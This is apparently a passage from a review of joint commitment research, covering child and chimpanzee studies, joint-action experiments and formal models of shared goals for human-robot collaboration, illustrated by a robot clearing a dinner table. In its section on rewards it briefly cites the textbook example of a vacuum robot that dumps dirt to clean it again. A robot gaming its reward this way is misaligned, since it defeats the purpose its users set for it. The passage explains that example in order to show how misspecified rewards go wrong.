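### Agreements and leave-taking

If children think of a joint game as binding, they should react differently to a partner who has agreed to play than to one who merely happens to be playing. *Young Children's Understanding of Joint Commitments* (Gräfenhain, Behne and colleagues, 2009) tested this. An adult either agreed with a child to play a game together or joined in uninvited with what the child was already doing, and then stopped playing. The 24 three-year-olds tried to bring her back, or waited for her to start again, more often if there had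 been an agreement. The 24 two-year-olds showed no such difference.

In a second experiment, the researchers enticed 30 three-year-olds and 30 four-year-olds away from what they were doing with an adult. If they had agreed to play with her, the children more often acknowledged that they were leaving, for example by looking at her or handing her the toy.

The children's ages pose a problem for the shared intentionality hypothesis. Tomasello and colleagues hold that infants begin to share goals at about nine months and form joint plans by about 14 months, and they describe a shared goal as a shared commitment. If two-year-olds react the same way whether or not a partner has agreed to anything, the 18-month-olds who called the adult back may not have thought he was breaking a commitment. They may have shared a goal with him only in Butterfill's sense, which would fit Butterfill's view that joint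 action begins before children understand much about minds. Alternatively, two-year-olds may recognise commitments but assume that anyone who joins in has made one.

The leave-taking result fits Gilbert's view that an agreement creates an obligation, but it doesn't establish it. On her account, a participant needs the other's agreement to stop without fault. A child who hands over a toy as she leaves is giving notice, which is less than asking for permission. Bratman could say that the child had led the adult to rely on her, and that children learn early not to let people down without warning. An experimenter could separate these explanations by testing children who had agreed to play but knew that nobody was relying on them.

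### Wild chimpanzees, and toddlers with other toddlers

In a commentary published with the 2005 article, the primatologist Christophe Boesch objects that the hypothesis ignores most of the evidence from wild chimpanzees. Chimpanzees in the Taï forest in Ivory Coast hunt monkeys in groups, and the hunters took complementary roles in 77% of the 274 group hunts that observers followed. A driver pushes the prey slowly in one direction, and blockers climb trees to stop it from scattering. A chaser may run after it, and an ambusher climbs ahead to cut off its escape. Individual hunters can perform most of the roles and may change roles during a hunt, so Boesch thinks they show the role reversal that is supposed to be a sign of shared goals.

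Tomasello and colleagues think that each chimpanzee in a monkey hunt just looks at the state of the chase and does what is best for itself at that moment. Boesch disagrees because drivers make only 1% of the captures and get about a third as much meat as the animal that makes the catch, while chimpanzees that follow the hunt from the ground make 81% of the captures. He argues that a selfish chimpanzee would therefore wait on the ground, and group hunts would become rare, but the Taï chimpanzees hunt about 250 times a year.

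This isn't conclusive, since a driver that gets a small share may still do better than it would if every chimpanzee waited on the ground and no monkey fell. Boesch claims only that the hunts are compatible with shared goals. The hunts might also meet Butterfill's conditions, if each hunter expects the others to go after the same monkey and expects the catch to result from what they all do. But observers in a forest can't make one hunter stop halfway to see whether the others try to bring it back.

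The psychologists Celia Brownell, Sara Nichols and Margarita Svetlova point out in another commentary that the evidence about infants comes from children acting with adults. They find little collaboration between toddlers of the same age until the end of the second year or well into the third. Twelve-month-olds who know each other exchange looks or sounds less than once an hour. Warneken and colleagues cite an earlier study of toddlers in pairs, in which children younger than 30 months almost never responded to a breakdown with a gesture or a command. They accept that an adult partner probably makes collaboration easier, because adults are more predictable than children and keep to the task. The adult may therefore supply some of the coordination that seems to come from the child. Brownell and her colleagues agree that human culture depends on shared intentionality, but they doubt that infants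 start out with a general motivation to share. They suggest that attachment to particular adults may be what first makes sharing rewarding.

In a commentary on the evolutionary part of the hypothesis, the linguist Derek Bickerton thinks that apes and children differ mainly in degree in how they share intentions, whereas language is unlike anything that came before it. He finds it more plausible that language came first and that language and shared intention then developed together. Tomasello and colleagues had already argued that linguistic communication makes no sense without the ability to understand and share intentions. Experiments on living apes and toddlers are unlikely to settle which came first.

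### What adults take in about a partner's task

Adults swap roles and help each other so readily that experimenters have to look for subtler effects. *Turning on the we-mode* (Sarabi, Gillebaart and de Ridder, 2025) reviews 34 publications on how acting together affects behaviour. In one experiment, participants moved a peg across a board with a research assistant posing as another participant. They moved the peg further if the assistant was helpful, which left the assistant less to do. In other experiments, groups of three or four people reported feeling closer after only imagining that they had acted together, so such reports are poor evidence that people acted jointly. All the studies used laboratory tasks, mostly with pairs and never with groups of more than four.

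A bolder claim is that people represent a partner's task even when they have no need to. The best-known evidence is the joint Simon task, which Sebanz, Knoblich and Prinz introduced in *Representing Others' Actions* (2003). It builds on an older finding about people working alone:

1. One person has a left key and a right key. She sees pictures of a hand with a red or green ring on its index finger, and presses one key for red and the other for green. The direction in which the finger points has nothing to do with her task, but she responds faster when it points towards the key she needs. This is a version of the Simon effect.
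2. She now has only one key. She responds to one colour and does nothing when the other appears. The direction of the finger makes little difference.
3. A second person sits down beside her and responds to the other colour with the other key. Her own task is exactly what it was in step 2, but the effect of the finger's direction comes back.

Sebanz and her colleagues concluded that each person represents her partner's action much as she would represent her own. When the finger points towards the partner, she represents the partner's response as well, and it competes with hers and slows her down. This happens even though she gains nothing by it and nobody has told her to pay attention to the partner.

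Dolk, Hommel and colleagues (2013) replaced the partner with objects in *The (Not So) Social Simon Effect*. Participants responded to sounds from the left or right while sitting next to a Japanese waving cat, a clock or a metronome, and the effect still appeared. The researchers propose that a person alone with one key has no reason to think of it as the left key. If something conspicuous is moving or ticking on her right, she uses position to tell her action apart from it. Her key then counts as the left one, so she responds faster to a sound from the left.

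A human partner is also conspicuous, so the effect alone doesn't show that people represent a partner's task, although they may well do so. A researcher who found the same effect with a robot in the next seat would have to show that a metronome would not have produced it too.

Mirror neurons, which researchers discovered in monkeys, fire both when the animal grasps an object and when it sees another individual grasp one. Some theorists have thought they underlie people's ability to cooperate. Pacherie and Dokic (2006), in *From mirror neurons to joint actions*, argue that mirror neurons aren't a sufficient basis for shared intentionality, though they may help partners adjust to each other's movements. One reason for doubt is that people who divide up a task have to know who is doing which part, and a cell that responds the same way to both actions doesn't register who is acting.

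Each person in a joint Simon task could do her half alone. In *What's Yours Is Mine*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs a task in which they depended on each other to succeed. Fifteen pairs of strangers sat side by side and searched the same screen of small pictures, one person for animals and the other for plants. Each pressed a key to report whether there was a target, and a round counted as a success only if both were right. Afterwards, in separate rooms, they took a surprise memory test with 60 pictures from the search and 60 new ones.

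Participants recognised 79% of the old pictures from their own category, 54% of those from their partner's, and 29% of the irrelevant ones, which neither had been looking for, though each of these pictures had appeared three times. They also mistook about a quarter of the new pictures for old ones, so they had learned very little about the irrelevant pictures but a fair amount about their partner's. When 15 new pairs of participants saw pictures of vehicles, clothing and household utensils, they again recognised more of their partner's pictures (76%) than of the irrelevant ones (44%). In a third experiment, participants still recognised more of their partner's pictures three days later (63% compared with 45%).

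The pairs in the third experiment then swapped categories and searched again, and they were faster than on the first day. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that people who act together are prepared to take over each other's roles. They admit that participants had just seen the pictures again in the second memory test, which may have sped up the search. Practice could also explain the faster times, because no pairs kept their old categories for comparison. The evidence that a partner's targets distract people during the search is weaker than the paper's discussion suggests. Li and colleagues write that people were slower in all three experiments when only the partner's target was on the screen, but the difference was statistically significant only in the second experiment and the later session of the third.

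It is also unclear whether cooperation caused the memory advantage, because all the pairs were cooperating. Someone who knows that plants matter to the person beside her may notice plants more even when the two aren't cooperating. Li and colleagues describe earlier experiments by He and colleagues in which pairs sat side by side but did separate searches. Those participants also remembered more pictures from each other's categories than from a neutral one. Li and colleagues think that people represent the whole activity as something "we" are doing, but they also discuss the possibility that people simply keep track of what a partner is likely to know. To find out whether the joint goal makes a difference, researchers would have to compare pairs who can only succeed together with pairs who do the same searches independently.

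## Formal models of goals and of joint intentions

People often mentally represent a partner's part of a task without being asked. A robot represents it only if someone has designed it to, and designers can choose from several formal models. Some models leave out the partner, while others specify each team member's beliefs and desires about the others. At Ana's table, the choice of model affects how the robot can interpret the plate she leaves for her late guest.

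### Conditions on the state of the world

The simplest model is the goal condition of symbolic planning, in which a planner works with named objects and the relations between them. Suppose two plates remain on the table and the robot can carry one at a time. Its goal condition might be:

*in(plate1, kitchen) and in(plate2, kitchen) and not held(plate1) and not held(plate2)*

The planner also needs rules about what the robot's actions do. In *Towards a Theory of Intentions for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Gomez, Sridharan and Riley (2019) write such rules for a robot that moves objects around an office. Moving to a place puts the robot there, and picking up an object puts it in the robot's hand. The robot can't pick up an object that is somewhere else, and anything in its hand is wherever the robot is.

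A simple planner tries out sequences of actions in its model before the robot moves. From the table, the robot could pick up plate 1, pick up plate 2 or go to the kitchen. The planner works out what state each action would lead to and which actions are possible from there, and continues until it reaches a state that satisfies the condition. The shortest solution takes seven actions: pick up one plate, go to the kitchen, put it down, come back, pick up the other, go to the kitchen and put that down. Without the two "not held" clauses, the plan could end after six actions with the robot still holding the second plate, because a plate held by a robot in the kitchen is also in the kitchen.

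The condition doesn't mention Ana or give a reason for moving the plates, so the planner would produce the same plan whether she wanted a tidy room or was about to sell the table. Gomez and colleagues' model of an office also gives other people no goals or plans. The robot considers that somebody may have moved an object or locked a door only when it has to explain an unexpected observation.

A robot of this kind can still adjust to people to some extent. In one of Gomez and colleagues' examples, a robot has to take two books to the library. If it delivers one and sees that the other is already there, it should abandon the rest of its plan. Their design does this by storing each plan together with its goal. The robot acts on the plan without delay, keeps to it while the goal is unmet, and drops it when it would no longer lead to the goal. This is fairly close to an intention in the sense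 of a settled plan. If Ana took the second plate to the kitchen herself, the robot would notice and stop. But if she leaves it on the table on purpose, the robot sees the plate where its model predicted and goes to fetch it.

Designers can write richer conditions that cover whole future courses of events, as De Giacomo and Lespérance (2020) do in *Goal Formation through Interaction in the Situation Calculus*. A goal could then be that the guest's plate stays on the table until he has eaten. In their model, goals can also change through conversation. Suppose Fred, an artificial agent, wants to watch a film or play cards, and Barney proposes a film or tea in the garden. Fred might adopt Barney's options, keep his own, or want only the film, the option they share. The model has 16 such patterns. Barney affects Fred's goals by making proposals, so Ana, who proposes nothing, would have no effect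 on them.

A condition can also leave out things the robot doesn't know about. Walker and colleagues point out that a robot's stored information about a home is never complete, and they don't want planners to assume that anything missing from it doesn't exist. The condition above leaves out a third plate hidden behind the bread basket, so the robot could satisfy the condition while that plate is still on the table.

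### Rewards

A goal condition is either satisfied or not, whereas a reward function gives each state a number, which lets a robot weigh a tidier table against the risk of breaking a glass. The robot looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. Designers usually discount later rewards by multiplying a reward *t* steps away by *γ* to the power *t*, where *γ* is between 0 and 1. If *γ* is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 one step away and as about 3.5 ten steps away, so the robot does better by finishing sooner.

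A goal condition is a special case of a reward function. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) represents a goal as a reward of 1 in every state that satisfies it and 0 in all others.

Badly chosen rewards can lead to absurd behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns a reward whenever it cleans up dirt. Its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. Likewise, a robot that earned a point for each plate it put down in the kitchen would do best by carrying plates back to the table so that it could bring them in again.

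Rewarding the robot for the state of the table instead of for carrying dishes would fix this, but it wouldn't help the late guest. If the robot earns a point for each dish that ends up in the kitchen, it earns one point fewer when it leaves his plate on the table. The designer could add a reward for keeping a place when someone is late, but only after thinking of late guests. Ana still has no goals in this model, and she affects the robot's total points only by moving things.

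### Inferring a goal from what someone does

In goal inference, the robot treats Ana's behaviour as evidence about what she wants. It has a list of goals she might have, a starting probability for each (the prior), and an estimate of how likely she would be to take various actions under each goal. When she acts, the robot uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal.

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.8 that Ana wants to clear everything and 0.2 that she wants to leave one place. It then sees her take the plates on either side of one plate and leave that one behind. The robot's model gives this a probability of 0.1 if she wants everything cleared and 0.8 if she wants to leave a place. It multiplies each prior by the matching probability:

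- clear everything: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
- leave one place: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

The two products add up to 0.24, and dividing each by that total gives 1/3 for "clear everything" and 2/3 for "leave one place". Leaving the plate was eight times as likely under "leave one place", which outweighs the four-to-one prior against that goal.

If Ana skipped the plate again on her next trip and the robot counted this as independent evidence, the probabilities would become 1/17 and 16/17. It probably shouldn't, because whatever made her skip the plate the first time, such as food left on it, could easily make her skip it again.

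What the robot should do also depends on how much trouble its mistakes would cause. Suppose wrongly taking the plate and wrongly leaving it would each cause 12 units of trouble, while asking Ana would cause 3 because it interrupts her. Suppose also that her answer would tell the robot for certain which to do.

| What the robot has seen | Probability that she wants a place left | Average cost of taking the plate | Average cost of leaving it | Cost of asking | Best choice |
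|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.2 | 2.4 | 9.6 | 3 | Take it |
| Ana skips the plate once | 2/3 | 8 | 4 | 3 | Ask |
| Ana skips it twice | 16/17 | 11.3 | 0.7 | 3 | Leave it |

Asking is better than acting when even the robot's best guess would carry a higher average penalty than the question. The better choice can change if one mistake has a much smaller penalty than the other. If the penalty for wrongly leaving the plate were only 2, because Ana could pick it up on her next trip, then leaving it after the first skip would carry an average penalty of 2/3, and the robot should leave it without asking.

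In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) use the robot's uncertainty about the goal to decide when it should ask a question. The robot calculates the entropy of its probabilities for the possible goals, which is zero when one goal is certain and highest when all are equally likely. It asks a question when the entropy, as a share of its maximum, exceeds a penalty for interrupting. The penalty is high just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum, so the robot is less likely to ask again straight away.

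In Ana's case, the entropy is 0.72 of its maximum at the start, 0.92 after the first skip and 0.32 after the second. With an interruption penalty of 0.8, the robot would ask after the first skip, as in the table. But it would also ask when leaving the plate was the obvious choice and would do little harm, because the rule doesn't include how bad each mistake would be.

A more basic limit is that Bayes' rule only divides probability among the goals on the list. Suppose Ana skipped the plate because she now wants everything left where it is, since she thinks a half-cleared table would make her guest feel he had missed the party. If that goal is not on the list, the robot would become more confident that she wants to leave only one place, and would clear the rest.

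### A reward that belongs to the other player

In an assistance game, Ana is a second decision-maker who can take the robot's reasoning into account. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their version cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It consists of:

- the possible states of the world, the actions open to the person and to the robot, and the probabilities of what follows from each pair of actions;
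- a set of possible values of *θ*, a parameter that describes what the person wants;
- a reward function that depends on the state, both actions and *θ*, and gives both players the same reward;
- a prior over starting states and values of *θ*, which both players know;
- a discount factor.

Only the person knows the value of *θ*, so the robot is trying to maximise a reward it can only estimate. At each step both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did.

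In an assistance game, the robot's objective is always to maximise the reward for the person, and the robot changes only its estimate of what that reward is. An alternative is to infer a person's reward function from her behaviour and give it to the robot as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that a robot watching people in the morning would then learn to want coffee for itself, which is of no use to anyone.

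Standard inference from behaviour also assumes that the person acts as if the robot weren't there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this is generally not the best way for her to act. In their example, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth *θ* to the person and a staple 1 − *θ*.

Suppose *θ* is 0.51 and the robot initially treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips. A robot that expected her to work that way would conclude that *θ* is between 0.5 and 1 and make 90 more. The 92 paperclips would be worth 46.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, and the robot takes this as a sign that she has no strong preference, it makes 50 of each and the total is worth 51. She gives up 0.02 on her own two items and gains about 4 overall. Because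 they share a reward, she has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, so the designer doesn't have to add either aim separately.

By the same reasoning, Ana should give the robot a sign. She could say "leave that one" or put a clean glass beside the plate, which would take a few seconds. Staying silent is a poor move in this game, so the model is more useful as advice on how to treat a robot partner than as a description of how a tired host behaves.

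Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that there is always a best pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's probabilities for *θ*, so the players needn't consult the whole history. The problem can still be very large. If Ana might want to keep back any combination of ten dishes, she has 1,024 possible goals. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier studies used at most about ten possible values of the reward parameter, whereas its environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰.

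The model's other assumptions are harder to satisfy at Ana's table. Its *θ* never changes, so it can't represent someone who changes her mind halfway through. If Ana instead always wanted to keep a place for anyone still to come, and merely remembered a fact, then she would know something about the world that the robot doesn't. This version of the model doesn't allow that, because the only thing she knows that the robot doesn't is her reward.

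Both players must also know the prior. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) keeps this assumption, which lets the person work out what the robot currently believes. Ana does not know whether her robot started at 0.8 or 0.3, so she cannot work out its current belief this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also leave for later work the case where several pairs of policies are equally good and the players must settle on one.

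A household may also contain people who want different things. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that learns from several people and then maximises the sum of their payoffs. This can give people a reason to mislead it. If Ana's brother slightly prefers a bare table, he might act as if he strongly prefers it. To mislead the robot, people may have to act against their own preferences, and Fickinger and colleagues examine how much this deters them.

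### Goals that nobody put on the list

Ma and colleagues extend the assistance game to goals that a designer hasn't listed. They replace the fixed *θ* with a set of goals that can grow and shrink during a conversation. A shopper might first ask for cake ingredients, then specify a vanilla cake for 12 people, then add that it must be dairy-free. The reward is the number of current goals the robot has satisfied.

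There are infinitely many possible goals, so exact inference isn't practical. Ma and colleagues' system, GOOD, approximates it with a language model, which proposes sets of goals after each round of dialogue and removes the unlikely ones. In one version, the language model compares these sets in pairs. The likelier set gets two win points, and the other gets two loss points. A tie counts as a win for both sets if both seem likely and as a loss for both if both seem unlikely. A set's score is its win points divided by its total points, so a set with 6 win points and 2 loss points scores 0.75.

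Ma and colleagues don't claim that the method is optimal. The score summarises a language model's comparisons and isn't calibrated against how often people actually have a given goal, so a score of 0.75 doesn't mean that goal is right three times in four.

GOOD relies on dialogue, so it doesn't help if Ana says nothing. BALI, Ghose and colleagues' system, uses both what a person says and what she does. A language model proposes goals that fit both, and the robot looks a few steps ahead for an action useful for the most plausible ones. Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated cooking sessions in which the cook was making one of 30 recipes and the robot didn't have the list of recipes.

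When BALI asked no questions, its best guess at the recipe was right 57.5% of the time, barely more often than GOOD's (56.7%). But BALI took 4.9 unnecessary steps per session, compared with 13.4 for GOOD. This may be partly because the right recipe was among BALI's top three guesses 98% of the time, and a step that suits all three is seldom wasted. With about two questions per session, BALI's best guess was right 75% of the time, or 79% with a larger language model.

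The simulated cooks were easier partners than Ana because they made no mistakes, took strict turns with the robot and never changed their goal. In a demonstration with a real robot arm, BALI took 12 to 14 seconds to decide on each step, long enough for Ana to take a plate to the kitchen and come back.

Neither system has been shown to handle a person who changes their mind without saying so. GOOD can revise its goals only in response to conversation. BALI can learn from actions, but it was tested only with people whose goal stayed the same.

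### A goal that a team can't drop in silence

Two models of teamwork from the 1990s specify the attitudes of every member, so a person and a robot would have to meet the same conditions. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts a convoy with ordinary traffic, in which drivers coordinate without being a team. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) explains why matching individual intentions aren't enough to keep a convoy together. In its example, one driver leads another who doesn't know the way home. Each intends to do his part, and both know this. When the follower has car trouble and pulls over, the leader may conclude that the follower now recognises the road, and drive on. Even if the leader would stop, the follower can't be sure he will, so he may be reluctant to pull over.

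Their solution builds on an account of individual commitment. A person has a persistent goal if she believes that something isn't yet the case, wants it to be, and goes on wanting it until she believes that it has come about, that it never will, or that her reason for wanting it has gone. The version for two uses mutual belief, which is like common knowledge except that the beliefs may be false. Ana and her robot have a joint persistent goal to get the table clear, for some reason *q*, if:

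1. they mutually believe that the table isn't clear now;
2. they mutually believe that each of them wants it to be clear at some point;
3. until they mutually believe that it is clear, that it never will be, or that *q* no longer holds, they mutually believe that each has at least a weak goal to clear it.

A person has a weak goal that the table be clear if she does not believe it is clear and wants it to be. She also has one if she believes the table is clear, or that it never will be, and wants both herself and her partner to believe this.

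The duty to inform follows from the third condition. Suppose the robot finds that the table can't be cleared because the kitchen has no room for the last dishes. It must then stop trying. But until Ana also believes the job is impossible, the robot must still have a weak goal, and the only kind left is to get them both to believe it. So it has to tell her. Ana can keep working even if she suspects that the robot has given up, because she can count on it to tell her if her work is pointless.

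The late guest is a more awkward case because none of the three kinds of weak goal covers it. Suppose *q* is that everyone has eaten. When Ana remembers the guest, she privately learns that *q* is false. Strictly, she has to keep the goal of a bare table until she and the robot mutually believe that *q* is false, so she has to tell the robot before she can drop the goal.

If Ana silently keeps the plate back, the definition implies that the two never had a joint persistent goal, because the third condition concerns how long their attitudes last. Whether they were committed when they started therefore depends on what she does ten minutes later. This is odd if a joint commitment is supposed to be something she can break.

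The definition is weaker than Gilbert's account in that Ana can stop without her partner's agreement, provided both come to believe that the goal cannot be achieved or that the reason for it is gone. It is stronger in that each member must have a persistent goal of her own, as Levesque and colleagues prove, whereas Gilbert holds that people can share an intention that none of them personally has. "Commitment" also means less here than it does for Gilbert. It means only that a goal persists under certain conditions, and the logic doesn't give Ana the standing to rebuke a robot that lets her down.

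Levesque and colleagues define a joint intention as the partners' joint persistent goal to have done something together while mutually believing throughout that they were doing it. They think this explains why people say "ready" before they lift something together and "uh-huh" while they work. Neither partner is committed to doing a part regardless of the other, so if a robot can't lift its end of a table, the person helping it needn't lift the other end.

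The theory assumes that the partners can always reach the mutual belief they need, though this may take some effort. If the robot says that the kitchen is full, it also has to know that Ana heard. She can say "OK", but then she has to know that the robot heard that, and so on. Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem. Two generals whose messengers may be captured can never establish common knowledge of a plan to attack, however many confirmations get through. People in the same room mostly avoid the problem because each can see the other listening. A robot would have to notice that Ana was listening, and she would have to be able to tell that it had noticed.

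Telling Ana things also takes up her attention, which the definition doesn't account for. If a single teaspoon is out of the robot's reach, the table can't be completely cleared, so the robot would have to tell her about the teaspoon.

Ana and the robot also have no joint commitment if she doubts that the robot has the goal or believes that it doubts her. Levesque and colleagues accept this, and say that their account describes what a commitment would be but not how to recognise a genuine one.

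### Plans that include a partner's success

Two people can have a joint persistent goal and still disagree about how to reach it. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, also deal with the means, in a model called SharedPlans. In their main example, Kate and Dan make dinner. Kate makes an appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they make the dessert together. Neither needs to know every detail of the other's dish, but they can't both use the same pan at the same time, and they both have to know how they will make the dessert. To have a collaborative plan, the members of a group need:

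1. mutual belief in at least part of a recipe, meaning a set of smaller actions that together amount to the whole;
2. individual intentions that the group do the whole action, and that the others succeed in their parts;
3. individual or shared plans for the parts.

Any of these may be incomplete while the group is still planning. For example, Kate may have decided on mushroom puffs but not yet chosen a recipe.

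The second requirement depends on a distinction between intending *to* do something and intending *that* something be the case. Kate intends to make the appetizer, which commits her to working out how and eventually to doing it. She can intend to do only her own actions, and only those she believes she can carry out. She also intends that Dan be able to make the lasagna. This rules out intending anything that conflicts with it, such as using his pan when he needs it, and can lead her to intend to help him, but it doesn't directly commit her to plan or do anything.

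The distinction offers a reply to Velleman's objection that nobody can settle what another person will do. Kate can intend that Dan succeed without settling what he does. She only has to treat his success as a constraint on her own plans and a reason to help. Critics might answer that this attitude is closer to a firm preference than to an intention.

Grosz and Kraus build their account entirely from individual attitudes, without Searle's primitive we-intentions, and argue that agents who meet their conditions also have the features that Bratman requires of shared cooperative activity. One of their worries about a group mental state is that the group's members would apparently have to be designed together, which Ana and a robot from a shop would not be.

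Suppose their recipe for clearing up is that Ana carries the dishes and the robot loads the dishwasher. If the robot intends that she succeed, it should keep out of the doorway and have the rack pulled out when she arrives. If Ana decides to leave one plate behind without telling the robot, she has changed the recipe, and they no longer mutually believe that they are following the same one. The robot's intention that she succeed at least gives it a reason to ask why she keeps walking past that plate.

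In Grosz and Kraus's model, people can also contract out part of a plan. If Kate and Dan are renovating their house, they can hire someone to redo the floors, who presumably needn't share their plan for the house. Ana could use her robot in the same way. The loading would be part of her own plan, and the robot would plan only how to load. Ana and the robot might still move the same dishes in the same order as they would with a SharedPlan.

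The model also requires people to believe they can do whatever they intend to do. Grosz and Kraus admit that this requirement is too strong. They would rather use probabilities but had not found a suitable way to calculate them. They offer their definitions as a specification for designers, not as something for a robot to run directly, so a designer still has to find a program that meets them.

### Asking what "we" should do

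Partners who want exactly the same result may still fail to coordinate. Suppose Ana and the robot are loading a dishwasher together. It has one rack for plates and one for glasses, and only one rack can be out at a time. The work goes quickly if both start with plates and slowly if both start with glasses. If they start with different things, they get in each other's way. Each cell below lists Ana's payoff first, then the robot's.

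| | Robot starts with plates | Robot starts with glasses |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana starts with plates** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Ana starts with glasses** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Starting with plates is hard to justify if Ana and the robot each ask only what is best given what the other will do, even though it seems the obvious choice. If *p* is the probability that the robot starts with plates, Ana can expect 3*p* from plates and 1 − *p* from glasses, so she should choose plates if *p* is more than 1/4. But what the robot does depends in the same way on what it expects of her. If each expects the other to start with glasses, then glasses are the best choice for both.

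In team reasoning, people ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" *Two Kinds of We-Reasoning* (Hakli, Miller and Tuomela, 2010) describes this approach, following a theory by the economist Michael Bacharach. Someone who reasons this way about the dishwasher compares the four cells, sees that the pair does best if both start with plates, and does her part by starting with plates. She doesn't first have to predict what the other person will do.

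*Planning in the we-mode* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2016) combines this idea with the view that rational agents act on long-term plans. The "we-mode" is Tuomela's term for acting from a group's point of view rather than one's own. A robot could plan this way by choosing the joint plan that is best for Ana and itself as a pair, then carrying out only its own steps. More common methods start with a separate plan for each agent and try to fit the plans together.

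The method works only if Ana reasons in the same way. If she always starts with glasses out of habit, a robot that starts with plates gets nothing, while one that also starts with glasses gets 1. The method also needs a single best option. If starting with glasses were worth 3 as well, the question of what "we" should do would have two equally good answers, and the partners would need a signal or a custom to choose between them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set aside the same problem by assuming that the players can coordinate in advance.

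Both partners also have to use the same payoffs. Once Ana has remembered her guest, she thinks the best plan for the pair leaves his plate on the table. The robot's payoffs have not changed, so its best plan for the pair still puts every dish in the kitchen. Even if each asks what "we" should do and reasons correctly, Ana will leave the plate and the robot will come back to fetch it.

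## Robots built to carry out shared plans

A definition of teamwork leaves practical questions open, such as how a robot that can't speak should tell its partner that it has finished a step, or what it should do when the partner doesn't answer. Laboratories that built robots for joint tasks had to settle them, and some of their answers apply directly to Ana's plate.

### Taking turns with Leonardo

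Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, describe Leonardo, an expressive humanoid about 75 centimetres tall that they programmed at the MIT Media Lab in the mid-2000s. They were working with NASA, which wanted a robot to help astronauts with maintenance. Operators had mostly controlled NASA's robot remotely, which tired them, and long delays made it hard for the robot to work alongside people. Hoffman and Breazeal wanted a robot that could do its share of the work by itself. They took much of their design from Cohen and Levesque's theory, in which a team member who drops the goal must tell the others.

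Leonardo stores a task as a tree of smaller tasks and actions, with a goal at every level. Each goal is either to change something in the world, such as getting a button lit, or simply to do something once. In one task, Leonardo has to turn on button A, switch button B off and on, and touch button C. If A is already lit, Leonardo leaves it alone, and if A doesn't light when pressed, Leonardo presses it again. Leonardo touches C exactly once, whatever state the buttons are in.

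When a person asks to do a task together, Leonardo works through the tree like this:

1. It checks whether the goal of the current step has already been met. If so, it takes the step off its list.
2. If the step consists of smaller steps, it puts those on the list.
3. If it can do the next action, it offers to by pointing to itself. If it can't, it looks from the button to the person and holds out its arms for help.
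4. It waits for a response. The person can tell it to go ahead, say that she will do it, or just do it. If she does nothing for a while, Leonardo treats that as agreement.
5. It monitors the goal of the step, whoever is acting, and marks progress with a glance or a nod.

A sample session shows why Leonardo tracks goals instead of following a script. Leonardo and a person had turned three buttons on and were turning them off again. The person had moved button 1 out of Leonardo's reach, so Leonardo asked for help and she pressed it. Then she pressed button 3 while Leonardo was still pressing button 2. Leonardo looked at button 3, looked back at her and nodded. A robot following a fixed list of its own actions might have pressed button 3 next, turning it back on.

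The published evidence is thin. Hoffman and Breazeal print one transcript and describe a few button tasks, without saying how many people tried them. They also mention early results from a study with untrained users, who found it easier to tell what was going on inside the robot and were somewhat more efficient. These results show that the design works on button tasks, but they don't show how well it would work with a stranger in a kitchen.

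Hoffman and Breazeal call Leonardo's repeated pressing a commitment to the goal, in that the goal persists until Leonardo detects success. But a joint persistent goal also requires mutual belief that both partners want the outcome. Leonardo's design does not record whether the person still wants the buttons lit after she asks for the task, and it treats her silence as consent.

At Ana's table, Leonardo would point to itself before fetching the guest's plate, to give her a chance to object. If she was talking to a friend and missed the gesture, Leonardo would fetch the plate anyway. Hoffman and Breazeal considered having the robot repeat its offer, but thought it more reasonable to proceed and accept correction. That seems right for buttons, since a wrong press is easy to undo. Leonardo can ask for help, but it can't detect when the person needs help.

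### Keeping track of what the person believes

Leonardo's nods are meant to keep both partners informed, but Leonardo doesn't keep a separate record of what the person has taken in. Engineers at LAAS, a research laboratory in Toulouse, gave their robots such a record. Clodic, Ransan and colleagues, in *A management of mutual belief for human-robot interaction*, start from the problem that mutual belief depends on two minds and a robot has no access to the person's. It can only store estimates. For any fact, such as that the robot has detected a visitor, their robots can hold four entries:

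1. the robot believes it;
2. the robot believes that the person believes it;
3. the robot believes that the person believes that the robot believes it;
4. the robot believes that the person believes that the robot believes that the person believes it.

"Believes" here means that the robot has stored the entry and acts on it. True mutual belief would have infinitely many levels, but the engineers stop at four. They call the result "unilateral mutual belief", which is accurate because all four entries are in the robot and the person may hold none of these beliefs.

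Their museum guide, Rackham, shows how the entries build up. When its camera picks up a visitor's face, Rackham has only the first entry, because the visitor can't tell that it has seen her. It can add the others if it shows the camera picture on its screen, with a square around her face, and she looks at the screen. Museum visitors had also found Rackham's first movements incoherent because they didn't know how it planned a route, so the engineers showed the route on a map. Jido, a mobile robot with an arm, needs such entries for safety. It must establish that it and the person perceive each other before it moves its arm towards her.

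Either partner can propose a task or a change of plan, suspend the task, give it up as impossible, or cancel it as no longer relevant. These acts largely correspond to the conditions for dropping a joint persistent goal. The robot distinguishes clear acts from unclear ones. If it detects what may have been a nod, it asks whether that meant yes. If the person stops working without explanation, it asks whether she wants to suspend the task.

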